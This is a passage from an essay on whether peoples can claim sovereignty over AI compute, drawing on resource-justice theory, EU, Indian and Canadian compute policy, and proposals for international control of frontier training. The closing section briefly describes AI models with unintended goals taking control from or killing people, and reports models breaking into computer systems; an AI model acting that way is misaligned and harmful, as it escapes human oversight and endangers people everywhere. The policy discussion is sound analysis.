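The doctrine of permanent sovereignty over natural resources does not cover chips. In *Against ‘permanent sovereignty’ over natural resources*, the political theorist Armstrong (2015) follows international usage and defines natural resources as raw materials that humans did not create. That includes the river that cools a data centre and the gas or wind that powers it, but not the processors inside. A people can therefore already use the doctrine to decide whether a data centre can use their water. That power matters because compute has the heaviest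 physical footprint of any part of sovereign AI, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Extending the doctrine to chips requires an argument by analogy, which works only if the reasons for giving peoples control over their oil also apply to chips.

### Who made it

Different parties can hold different rights over a resource, as with the four powers over compute. Armstrong lists eight: the rights to access the resource, take some of it away, sell it, earn income from it, exclude others, set the rules for its use, regulate its sale and regulate who earns what from it. Permanent sovereignty gives all eight to one state, and Armstrong asks whether any argument justifies that.

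David Miller thinks a nation has a claim to the value it adds to its territory, for example by draining swamps and digging wells. Armstrong objects that the people who do the improving are often not the nation, since foreign companies with workers and shareholders in many countries extract much of the world's oil and metal. There are also resources that nobody has improved, such as undiscovered minerals. And where a nation did add value, the fitting reward is a share of the income, which is only one of the eight rights.

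Miller replies that the income will never be secure unless institutions representing the nation control the territory. Armstrong answers that if foreigners also added value, exclusive national control leaves *their* income insecure, so Miller's argument supports shared control in which every contributor has a voice.

The argument that people gain a claim to a resource by adding value to it fits chips far better than oil, because nearly all of a chip's value comes from human work. But that work happens in many countries, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If adding value gave people a say over how chips are used, people on three continents would have a say over a data centre in Texas.

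The owner of the data centre can fairly reply that it paid its suppliers. A carpenter who sells a table has no say over who sits at it, and the Dutch firm ASML sold its lithography machines at a price it accepted. Colonial peoples had a grievance about oil because they had seldom agreed freely to the terms. The argument from improvement therefore gives the supplying countries a weaker claim than Armstrong's reasoning first suggests, though it still undermines any claim that one nation built the machines alone. People whose writing went into training data without anyone asking or paying them have the best remaining complaint, but it concerns the models and gives them no obvious right to the chips.

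This argument gives countries outside the supply chain no claim to a share. In a later book, Armstrong hoped to make people's access to well-being more equal by redistributing the part of a resource's price that its seller did not create. Angell answers, in *Chris Armstrong on Global Equality and Special Claims to Resources*, that other people in the market created that value and have the same kind of claim to it as the seller has to the rest, so nothing remains to redistribute once they have all had their share. This is debatable for oil, since it seems odd that a country could earn a share of the price just by wanting to buy. Angell's argument is stronger for chips, because nature contributes so little of their value.

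### Whether anyone is attached to a chip

A people may also claim a resource because its way of life depends on it. Armstrong's example is the Saami, an Indigenous people of about sixty thousand who have herded reindeer in northern Europe for more than a thousand years. Money would not make up for losing the herds, because without them many Saami would no longer understand themselves as Saami. Armstrong accepts claims like this but doubts that they help states claim resources. Few nations have such a tie to any resource, let alone to every mineral in the ground. The Saami themselves live across Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and press their claims against those states.

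Moore (2021), in *Armstrong’s Resource-egalitarian theory and attachment*, thinks the exception is more common than Armstrong suggests. Most people have homes, relationships and plans bound up with a particular place, and so do peoples organised as states. She argues that these ties give the people who live there a right to make rules about their land and water. This right belongs to the people, who exercise it through the state, and Moore knows of no theorist of territory who defends the full legal doctrine. She and Armstrong both reject unlimited state ownership, and they disagree mainly about whether a people's ties to its territory are a starting point for justice or a special case that needs arguing for.

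Attachment hardly applies to compute by Moore's own test. Another city could not compensate a people for losing Jerusalem, but drivers don't mind which fuel they use as long as it gets them there. Chips are like fuel in this respect. A ministry would gladly swap its H100s for newer processors, and its staff might not notice if the work moved to another building. The land under a data centre can matter deeply to the people who live on it, but that is usually a reason not to build there.

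A people is more plausibly attached to its language than to compute. Yew and colleagues report that South Korean efforts to build national models gained force after GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. A people can reasonably care who decides how a model uses its language and describes its history. But it can act on that concern by training or adapting a model on rented chips, so even here the attachment is to the model rather than the compute.

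Angell thinks it shouldn't matter whether a resource is replaceable. Suppose Wilma plans to swim all her life in the lake where her family used to swim, while Ximena plans to swim in any lake, river or sea. It would be strange to give Wilma a claim to her lake but Ximena no claim to any water. By the same reasoning, citizens who share a plan to run a welfare state have some claim to the resources that fund it, even if they care about their copper only as a source of money. Angell thinks states can justify much more control than Armstrong allows, though not control of everything.

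This helps the case for compute, because a people that plans to run its hospitals with AI needs chips, but not any particular ones. But it also bases the claim on need rather than attachment. To get from "enough resources" to "the resources at home", Angell also needs the practical argument that states already control what is on their territory and it is convenient to let them keep it. That argument does not help a country that has no data centres.

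### What a state needs in order to govern

The defence of national resource ownership that transfers best to compute is that states need resources to protect people's basic rights. Armstrong agrees, but thinks this justifies only limited ownership. It entitles a state to whatever it needs to meet its citizens' basic rights, which in a rich country is much less than all the country's natural resources. A poor country may need more than it has, in which case it has a claim on what other states hold.

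Dietrich reaches a similar conclusion by starting from self-determination. A people can't make real choices about its future without some material means, but it needs only enough to have a reasonable range of options. Those means could come from anywhere, so in principle two peoples could each govern themselves using resources from the other's territory. Natural wealth may not even help a people govern itself, since oil money has often fed corruption and propped up authoritarian governments.

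These points count against national ownership of oil, but they fit compute fairly well, because the supply of chips never had much to do with territory. A state needs enough computing to run its essential services, but the machines can be in another country if nobody can cut them off at will. The defence would cover the servers that run a hospital's models once the hospital could not work safely without them. It would not cover a cluster for training frontier models, because a state can protect its citizens' rights with models that others trained.

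John Rawls suggested another defence, that assets decay unless a definite owner is responsible for them. Armstrong answers that communities and international bodies have managed some forests and fisheries well, and that no state can look after the climate or the world's fresh water alone. Chips lose value quickly even with perfect care, so the waste to avoid is leaving them idle. A small country's cluster may be half-idle at night, when a pooled one could serve users in another time zone.

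### Control over what happens on the land

Dietrich prefers an explanation based on territory. If a foreign company or a global agency could decide to mine coal anywhere in a country, a vote by its citizens to make a valley a nature reserve would count for nothing. A people that governs a territory must therefore have the final say over the resources in it. This gives the people *control rights*, the power to decide whether and how anyone uses a resource, but not a right to all the *income* from it. A duty to share the proceeds with poorer countries would therefore be compatible with self-determination.

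A data centre resembles the mine in that it takes land, water and grid capacity that citizens might want for something else, so they should be able to refuse it or set conditions. This is a strong argument for giving a host people power over what foreign companies build, and Moore's point about who holds the right strengthens it. If the right belongs to the people, a ruler who trades the country's scarce water for a data centre that serves only the ruling family is misusing something the ruler doesn't own.

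But the right to refuse a data centre doesn't include a right to have one. The coal is in the valley whether or not anybody digs it up, whereas chips arrive only if someone sells them. Their owner can also remove them later without depleting the land.

Dietrich's distinction between control and income is useful where several states pay for one site. Dietrich argues that when a region secedes, the new state should control the mines on its territory but share the revenue with the old state if both paid to develop them. The old state's share shrinks as the new one pays for repairs and equipment. The share earned by the original investment would shrink much faster in a jointly funded data centre, because the partners have to replace the chips every few years.

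### A share for states without compute

A state with no compute can't say that it built the machines or that its way of life depends on particular machines, so its claim to compute has to rest on need. That claim is weak almost everywhere today, because governments still protect basic rights without frontier AI. It will get stronger if public services come to depend on frontier AI, especially if the older ways of running those services disappear.

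It isn't obvious who would owe the share, because a country without chips has no equivalent of the upstream neighbour that a country short of water can make a claim against. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a "global resource dividend", under which states keep control of their oil but pay a percentage of the revenue to the world's poor. Even a small levy of this kind on compute could be useful. One per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's rough ratio of 900 per million users, that would serve about 220 million people.

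The companies that own the chips would object that nobody made the oil, whereas they paid for the processors, so a levy on compute taxes their work. They have a point, so medicine is a better comparison than oil. Drug companies invent and make their products, yet many people think a country in an epidemic has some claim to them, based on its people's need rather than where the drugs came from. Dietrich takes no position on whether such duties extend across borders, and a reader who thinks they don't will also reject the levy on oil.

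Even a generous levy would not fully secure self-determination, which on Dietrich's account requires both enough options and freedom from outside coercion. A state that received its share as cash, or as hours on an American cluster, would have more options but could still lose them if the supplier's government objected to one of its laws.

### The holder state's claim to exclude

The United States could use the improvement argument for the opposite purpose. It could argue that American companies designed the chips, paid for the data centres and trained the models, so Americans have the right to decide who uses them. China could say the same of clusters that its companies built with Huawei's chips.

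This argument confuses a company's rights with a state's. A right that comes from building something belongs to the builder, and in June 2026 the builder, Anthropic, wanted to keep serving foreigners. The November rule on data centres is even harder to defend this way, because it restricts what a Malaysian company may do with chips it has bought. American taxpayers did contribute through research grants, courts and power lines. By Armstrong's reasoning, that entitles the state to some of the income, which it can collect as tax, but it doesn't obviously entitle it to veto customers.

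Territory is a better basis for the American claim. If a people may refuse to let anyone dig up its coal, Americans may presumably refuse to let a power plant in Tennessee supply electricity for running foreigners' models. Dietrich also holds that forcing a people to extract a resource usually limits its self-determination more than forbidding extraction does, because a ban leaves other uses of the land open. On that view, an order to supply foreigners would need a stronger justification than a cap on training. The difference is smaller for compute than for coal, because a data centre can give foreign users a few per cent of its time and remain free for other uses the rest of the time. The territorial argument also covers only machines in the United States, so it can't justify American control over a data centre in Malaysia.

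The best argument for denying someone compute is that they would use it to hurt others. Dietrich limits every people's control over its resources by the philosopher Joel Feinberg's harm principle, which defines harm as a significant setback to someone's interests that also violates their rights. This principle can justify withholding compute from a military planning an attack, but not withholding it just to stay ahead, because even a large loss of customers to a better competitor is not harm in Feinberg's sense. The June order fails this test for most of the people it affected. The November rule partly passes, because some Chinese customers would use large clusters for weapons or hacking, but it also applies to ordinary businesses.

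But a seller doesn't normally have to justify turning a customer away. Refusing to help wrongs someone only if there was a duty to help. Dietrich's example is a doctor who leaves a patient without urgent treatment to avoid being late for a dancing class. The doctor does wrong because doctors have a duty to treat patients, and a passer-by with no medical training would not be at fault in the same way.

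This partly settles whether a benevolent supplier would interfere with a country by cutting it off. If a state has a right only to the computing its people's basic rights depend on, refusing it the newest model is not interference, but cutting off its hospitals' computing is, at least if they have no alternative. A supplier that invited the hospitals to rely on it has taken on something like the doctor's duty, even if it was free to refuse them at first. The duty need not last forever, and might require only enough notice for the hospitals to find another supplier, which the June order did not give.

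### What the oil states got for their title

Legal ownership of a resource can be of little use to a people that can't run the industry. Yew and colleagues draw this lesson from Middle Eastern states that nationalised their oil but still depended on foreign expertise. The oil companies had trained local workers to operate particular machines and kept most of the engineering and research elsewhere.

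To compare oil with AI, researchers read the posts that Nvidia tagged "sovereign" on its corporate blog between 2019 and December 2025, along with material from the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and from the model developers Meta, Cohere and Hugging Face. They then compared these sources with historians' accounts of American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East.

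Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company presents its sales as partnerships in national development. When Aramco was still an American company in Saudi Arabia, it also spoke of partnership, and it hired historians and political scientists to help tell the story. Cloud companies market encryption to governments as a way to control data, while Nvidia markets similar tools to businesses as a help with government scrutiny. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company used complicated formulas to calculate royalties, which kept disputes focused on technical details rather than on who should control the oil. Developers of language models promise to preserve small languages, while one data-labelling firm paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, a gap that recalls the racial division of jobs and pay in the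 oilfields.

The study is good evidence of how companies talk but weaker evidence of what governments get, since a blog post is an advertisement and a contract may contain better terms. Its most practical suggestion is to measure how much skill stays in the country. After nationalisation, Aramco scored its suppliers on how many Saudis they trained, what they paid them and how much research they did locally. A similar score for AI would separate general engineering skills from practice with one vendor's products. For example, Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, but companies that use its NeMo software commercially need a licence that starts at $4,500 per processor per year.

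Compute gives a country less bargaining power than oil did, because a company that dislikes one country's terms for a data centre can often build in another, while an oil company had to go where the oil was. Huang has suggested that data is the local resource, and that countries shouldn't export it for others to refine and sell back. Yew and colleagues accept part of this and want contracts to count data as an asset that the country supplies. But data also gives a people less to bargain with than oil did, because a people that shares its data still has it and can't take back the copies that developers have already collected.

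Nationalising compute would also differ from nationalising oil, which stayed in the ground after foreign engineers left, so a new government had years to learn how to pump it. If a government seized a foreign-owned cluster, the machines would fall further behind the frontier every month, and it would need the same foreign suppliers to replace them.

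## How much control a national compute programme buys

Governments today are more likely to regulate foreign cloud companies, subsidise computing from private firms or build their own machines than to seize a foreign cluster. The European Union, which acts here much like a national regulator, relies mainly on rules. India relies on subsidies, and Canada combines subsidies with public machines. All three have gained some control but still depend on foreign suppliers.

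### Europe's four levels of cloud sovereignty

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June, nine days before the US order against Anthropic. The draft law reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold over 70 per cent. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" that public bodies would have to follow when buying them. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out detailed criteria, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) summarises all four levels.

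| Level | Main requirements | Can an American-owned provider qualify? | Foreign power to withdraw the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, with its machines and customer data there | Yes | Unchanged |
| 2 | Also staff in the EU, and an audit showing that no foreign owner or government can disrupt the service or make it enforce foreign sanctions | Yes, if it passes the audit | Smaller, if the safeguards work |
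| 3 | Also staff who are EU citizens, and no foreign control of the company | Only if the Commission approves its home country | Gone, as far as the operator is concerned |
| 4 | Also full control over the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | Almost certainly not | Gone for software too |

Public bodies would need at least level 1 for everything, and a higher level for activities that affect public order. Even level 1 probably excludes Chinese-owned providers, because it bars companies whose home country makes them report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, as China does.

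Level 2 addresses the problem that foreign users had in June 2026. It requires a provider that uses foreign software to have a written plan for replacing it if a foreign government imposes restrictions. It is less clear how an American company's European subsidiary could prove that it would keep running if the US government ordered it to stop. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the US CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach". A country's companies can be approved for level 3 only if the country has no measures that could make a provider disrupt a service, enforce an embargo or hold back the latest technology. After June, the United States would struggle to meet that condition.

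All four levels leave out hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips, so the United States could still refuse to supply spare parts and new generations of chips, which is a slower form of control. The proposal includes research into AI servers with European chips, but that will not produce a replacement for Nvidia's chips soon.

The law itself would cost little. The Commission budgets about €35 million of EU money and €54 million in fees for 2028 to 2034, mostly for staff and online platforms. Other programmes fund large clusters, and public bodies would pay for the higher levels through their cloud bills. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, calls the levels "a price list" and expects higher costs and some loss of capability in the short term.

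European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the law as a proposal on 18 November. Several EU organisations support it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Irion and Warso (2026) object in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it will probably preserve the status quo. Its effect depends largely on how governments apply the public-order test, since each one assesses its own activities. A government that finds few of them relevant to public order could leave nearly everything at level 1, where the US government's power is unchanged.

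### India's subsidised chips and Canada's mixed programme

India approved its AI Mission with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.2 billion, according to *Sovereign AI*. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that by 2026 the programme had 34,381 AI chips spread across 14 cloud companies. The chips are in many buildings, so in practice they can't work as one machine. Even if they were all H100s in one building, they would take about 14 months to repeat Grok 4's training. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to users, they could serve about 38 million of India's more than 1.4 billion people.

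The IndiaAI Mission mainly serves researchers and start-ups, and it makes a real difference to them. The government decides who gets subsidised hours and for what, which gives it some power to direct how the machines are used and to exclude people from the subsidised rate. The cloud companies own the machines and could withdraw them, but Indian courts can hold them to their contracts. Foreign companies and governments control the supply of new chips. One Indian tender included 1,050 of Google's AI chips, and a Biden-era US export rule, since repealed, would have capped how many chips India could buy.

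India had not released a fully home-grown foundation model by November 2025, though the government had chosen Sarvam AI to build one. The government also did not regularly publish how heavily the chips were used or how much researchers paid per hour. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much useful computing the money buys.

Canada's government set aside C$2 billion, about US$1.4 billion, for its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in 2024. That December, it planned to spend up to C$1 billion on public supercomputing, up to C$700 million on private data centres and up to C$300 million on helping smaller companies pay for computing. The 2025 budget assigned C$926 million to large-scale public AI infrastructure, most of it from money already set aside.

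Each part of the Canadian programme gives a different kind of control. A supercomputer that Canadian public institutions own and run gives them all four powers, though foreign chip suppliers can still apply slow pressure. A subsidy for computing time gives a company only the power to use machines. The first large grant for private computing, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian model developer Cohere to use a new data centre in Canada run by CoreWeave, an American company. The grant supports a Canadian developer and puts machines in Canada, but CoreWeave is under American jurisdiction and can still switch them off.

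### What the sovereignty products deliver

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues examined the main sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Stanford HAI, 2026). They searched mainly press releases, company blogs and partners' announcements for projects that the companies or their partners present as serving sovereignty. By June 2026 they had found Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-made AI data centres) in 25 countries and 18 OpenAI partnerships, about half of them tied to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

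Nvidia's product transfers the most control. A local telecoms company often runs the machines, and customers can download Nvidia's open-weight models, so day-to-day control of the system is local. But switching to AMD or Intel chips would mean rewriting a lot of code, so customers depend on Nvidia for replacements. Nvidia also needs American permission to export, and US controls on its chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, which gives the company a financial interest in recommending it.

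OpenAI offers countries stronger models but less control. It adapts them to local languages and can store data in the country, but customers can't inspect the models, retrain them independently or keep them. OpenAI can also change its plans, as it did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

Microsoft, Google and AWS sell three kinds of "sovereign" cloud:

- **The American company runs everything.** It adds software controls, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. These protect secrets, but they don't keep the service running. Microsoft and AWS promise to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, which amounts to admitting that such an order could reach them.
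- **A local company runs the cloud on American technology.** In France, S3NS uses Google's and Bleu uses Microsoft's. Washington has no direct command over a French operator, but the operator still needs updates from the United States. A buyer should ask how long the cloud could run safely without them. AWS has a variant in which staff living in the EU run a separate European cloud, but AWS owns it, so the legal protection is weaker.
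- **Local staff run a disconnected system.** It has no link to the American company's wider network and sometimes none to the internet. This gives the best protection against a sudden cut-off, and most of the customers are in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. The survey raises doubts about how disconnected some of these systems really are.

Meinhardt and colleagues find that these products often change what a customer depends on without making it independent. The customer may gain control over its data but become more reliant on one company's chips or software, and the most viable alternatives are usually American too. Smaller "sovereign" companies elsewhere also depend on foreign technology, since they typically use foreign chips and often adapt American open-weight models.

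The survey is better evidence of what companies offer than of what customers get, because contract terms may be stronger or weaker than those in press releases. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author consults for Google. These ties are a reason for some caution about the advice that governments should accept certain dependencies on American providers, though not for doubting a finding that contradicts the sponsors' marketing.

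### A model of how much sovereignty to buy

In *Sovereign AI*, Shalabh Kumar Singh and Shubhashis Sengupta of the consultancy Accenture try to turn the choice into a calculation. An imaginary planner divides a fixed budget among four "pillars": data, compute, models and norms (how well AI reflects local languages, values and priorities). The planner also decides how open the country should be to foreign technology and partners.

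Spending *x* on a pillar gives it a capacity of 1 − e^(−*ax*), which ranges from 0 to 1, where *a* measures how well the country turns money into results. Each additional rupee therefore adds less capacity than the one before. The models pillar also gets a bonus, θ × data × compute, because developers need both. The sovereignty score, *S*, is a weighted average of the four capacities.

Openness, *O*, runs from 0 for a closed country to 1 for a fully open one. Its benefits are *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more and more slowly, and its cost in exposure to foreign pressure is *pO*, which grows at a steady rate. The planner then maximises

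α*S* + (1 − α) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*

where α is the weight on sovereignty and λ is how much the planner minds risk. Two rules follow. The planner should fund each pillar until one more rupee would add the same amount of sovereignty in all of them. And the planner should open the country up until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

*O* = (1 − α)*g*/(λ*p*) − 1/*k*

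or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that most countries do best somewhere between closure and full openness, but this depends on the values used in their model. If α is 0.7, *g* is 1 and *k* is 4, the best level of openness is 0.35 when λ*p* is 0.5. With the same α, *g* and *k*, a country should be fully open when λ*p* is 0.2 and closed when λ*p* is 1.2 or more. Nobody has measured the risk, so the model doesn't yet show that a middle position is best.

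The model also can't show whether national compute reduces dependence, because sovereignty and openness are separate terms. Building a cluster raises *S* but leaves the penalty for exposure, *p*, unchanged, even though governments usually build clusters so that a foreign cut-off will hurt less.

Singh and Sengupta calculate a threshold that spending in India must meet. They take estimates from 1987 that raising one rupee of public money costs Indian society between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees, and divide them by an assumed α of 0.7 to get a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1. With an α of 0.5, the threshold would be 3.1 to 4.3. Neither range can yet be used to reject a project, because the model doesn't set a value in rupees for a point of sovereignty.

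The paper's practical advice for India is more useful than the number. It rates the country as fairly strong in data and compute but weak in models. It recommends keeping chip use above 75 per cent, with over 40 per cent of booked hours tied to Indian-language data, and adapting models for health, farming and welfare rather than building a single frontier model. It also recommends running AI for sensitive public services on Indian machines and writing exit terms into foreign contracts. This advice is sensible, but it is based more on a reading of India's situation than on the equations.

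The paper infers from heavy public investment in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that their governments care a lot about sovereignty and can raise money cheaply. With those inputs, its model supports a large programme. This is close to circular, since a government that wasted its money would look just as committed. The result therefore rests on the assumption that the governments' priorities are right.

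### The price of keeping up

The $35 billion cost of the New Carlisle data centre is roughly $50,000 per H100, including the building and power equipment. At that price, Canada's C$2 billion programme would buy fewer than 30,000 H100s. A site like New Carlisle would cost about 25 times as much as the Canadian programme and 30 times as much as the Indian one. Spending $35 billion would take about 1.5 per cent of Canada's annual GDP, or a tenth of Portugal's.

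The owner would also have to keep replacing the servers, which American cloud companies typically write off over five or six years. If servers made up 60 per cent of New Carlisle's cost, replacing them on that schedule would cost $3.5 billion to $4.2 billion a year, more than twice what Canada set aside for its entire strategy. This spending would only keep the site in working order. At the recent pace of growth, a cluster that matched the record for computing capacity when it opened would have less than one three-hundredth of the new record five years later. Growth may well slow, but a middle power could fall far behind even at half the recent pace.

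A chip that sits idle half the time costs twice as much per useful hour as one in constant use. The European Commission's research goals include raising average server use towards 50 per cent. A small country may find it hard to keep a large cluster busy.

A modest cluster for running models avoids most of this expense. Its owner doesn't need to match the largest training clusters and can replace machines slowly, and newer chips usually do the same work for less money.

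### Electricity and water

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates what a cluster of 1,024 H100s would use in different countries. With less efficient cooling and power equipment, the cluster would draw about 2.35 megawatts. The estimates below assume that the machines run at full power all year and use evaporative cooling.

| Country | Water per year (million litres) | Carbon dioxide per year (tonnes) |
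|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

These are rough figures from national averages, and a real site could differ a lot. They suggest that India's present programme is a small burden on water nationally. Scaled up to 34,381 chips, the Indian estimate is about 770 million litres a year, or half a per cent of the 150 billion litres that the country's data centres used in 2024. That water use could still matter to farmers who share a river basin with one of the sites.

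The paper argues that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable all at once. By its figures, the conflict is much milder in some places than in others. Kenya's cluster emits about a seventh as much as Bangladesh's because Kenya's electricity is cleaner, and the same machines in Sweden would emit only 412 tonnes. Immersing the chips in liquid to cool them would cut the Emirati cluster's water use by 98 per cent. A country with hydropower, such as Canada, can have a modest national cluster with little environmental damage.

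If the New Carlisle data centre used its full 1.1 gigawatts all year, it would consume nearly a fifth as much electricity as Portugal. A small country that built a frontier-scale data centre like this would have to add power stations or take electricity from other users.

### What partial control is good for

The best reason to pay for national compute is to keep essential services running through a foreign cut-off. Canada's public sector employs roughly 4.5 million people. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to users, about 4,000 H100s could serve all of them, at a cost of about $200 million at New Carlisle's price. If public servants relied heavily on software agents and needed ten times as many chips, the cost would be about $2 billion. Canada could afford either. With open-weight models and its own operators, the government could then maintain those services during a cut-off and would have years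 to find new chips.

The case for bargaining power is more disputed. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, argues that a capability gives a government leverage only if others can't easily do without it. Dozens of countries can buy Nvidia chips, so owning some gives a state no leverage. Christoph recommends that finance ministries ask what goal a project serves, how much leverage it brings and what else the money could do, and then pool or rent whatever fails the test. *Stop funding national champions fund benchmarks* calls compute sovereignty "a security blanket for policymakers". It recommends paying instead for tests that AI companies will compete to pass, which might cost under a million dollars each.

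A national cluster gives a state little power over others, but it can reduce the power that others have over the state. A supplier that threatens to cut off a tax office will get fewer concessions if the office can switch to its own machines the same afternoon. This works only if the fallback is ready and the staff have practised using it. By contrast, a good test of how well models handle Portuguese might improve every company's models, but it would not keep a Portuguese hospital running if those companies withdrew.

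National compute also helps people learn to build and run AI systems. Meinhardt and colleagues find that many of the commercial programmes give local developers their first real access to AI chips. Switzerland went further with Apertus, an open model that two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on public machines. Training took more than 10 million chip-hours, very roughly a thirty-fifth of what Grok 4 needed. Christoph would put Apertus in the research budget, because Switzerland published the model and so has nothing to withhold. But the project gave Swiss engineers experience of training a large model, and a state also needs people with that experience to adapt and check foreign models. A country that buys a finished system may not get that experience. Christoph warns that governments often become dependent after the sale, when only the supplier's staff know how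 to run the machines, and suggests that the contract include training places for local engineers.

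## Control by an international body

A national compute cluster can protect a country from being cut off by foreign suppliers, but not from a dangerous model trained abroad. Some researchers therefore want an international body, rather than individual countries, to control frontier training.

1. One state's training run can endanger people everywhere.
2. Self-determination gives no people a right to impose such a danger on others.
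3. No state can remove the danger by stopping alone.

If all three are true, peoples that want to govern themselves have a reason to put frontier training under common control, even if they never train a model of their own.

### From one training run to everyone's risk

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry mainly about AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers can't give a model particular goals by editing its weights by hand. A capable enough model with unintended goals could take control from people or kill them, no matter which country had trained it. Criminals could also use an obedient model to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons.

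The likelihood of the worst case is a matter of opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Nobody has a record of forecasting such events, so the survey shows that many informed people take the danger seriously but does not measure how large it is. Assessing smaller cross-border harms takes less guesswork. For example, a model that can break into computer systems, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, can break into systems in other countries.

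Some training runs could endanger outsiders, though most so far have not seriously harmed them. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so most proposals decide which runs to regulate by the amount of computation, which inspectors can measure before the model exists.

The claim about self-determination extends a limit that Dietrich places on a people's control over its coal or oil: they may not use it to harm others. A training run that goes well harms nobody, so the limit has to cover risk too. Laws often do this. Drunk driving, for example, is an offence even when the driver gets home safely. But states constantly impose small risks on one another through power stations, shipping and farming, and a ban on all such risks would leave no people free to do much. The limit should therefore depend on the size of the risk and whether anyone could undo the damage.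 A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to some 80 million expected deaths, and no parliament is entitled to accept that on the world's behalf. This objection does not apply to a run whose worst plausible result is more convincing spam.

A limit on training would also deprive outsiders of benefits, such as medicines that a better model might have helped to find. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. Failing to provide a benefit is usually a lesser wrong than exposing people to death, so the loss matters more to how long a limit should last than to whether to have one. The argument also doesn't establish who may enforce the limit, because the fact that dangerous training wrongs people in every country doesn't give any one country the authority to stop it.

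The United States could delay frontier AI development by pausing alone, but a country such as Portugal could not. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might give the world around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly assumes an American lead of about seven months. These estimates cover the time needed to reach the present frontier, and going beyond it would take longer. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so the frontier would probably advance much more slowly without the United States. By pausing alone, the United States could therefore gain more time than the six-month estimate suggests, but it would lose its lead and couldn't end the danger.

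The argument supports a shared limit on dangerous training, with enough checking for rivals to trust it. It is less clear whether the argument also supports a shared laboratory, and it gives little reason to stop a hospital from running an existing model that has proved safe.

### The plan to internationalise the atom

Governments have considered something similar for nuclear technology. In early 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel led by David Lilienthal to design a system of international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and own and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research and running reactors on "denatured" fuel,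 which the panel thought would be hard to turn into a bomb.

The panel chose ownership because it distrusted inspection. The same plant could make material for electricity or for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions. If only the authority could run such plants, any plant run by a government would be a violation, whatever the government intended. The panel also wanted to spread the plants across several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have plants on theirs.

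Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and proposed that the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission endorsed Baruch's approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

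Baruch's terms made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but he was already building a bomb and might have rejected better terms. Any talks on compute would face the same dispute over which side should make concessions first. A freeze would leave China behind while also requiring the United States to stop extending its lead.

Governments instead built a weaker system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but leaves them under national control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea left and then built one.

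Compute, like fissile material, is scarce, expensive and hard to make. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield answers critics' objection that AI is intangible software by arguing that the training run is physical and that inspectors could monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment.

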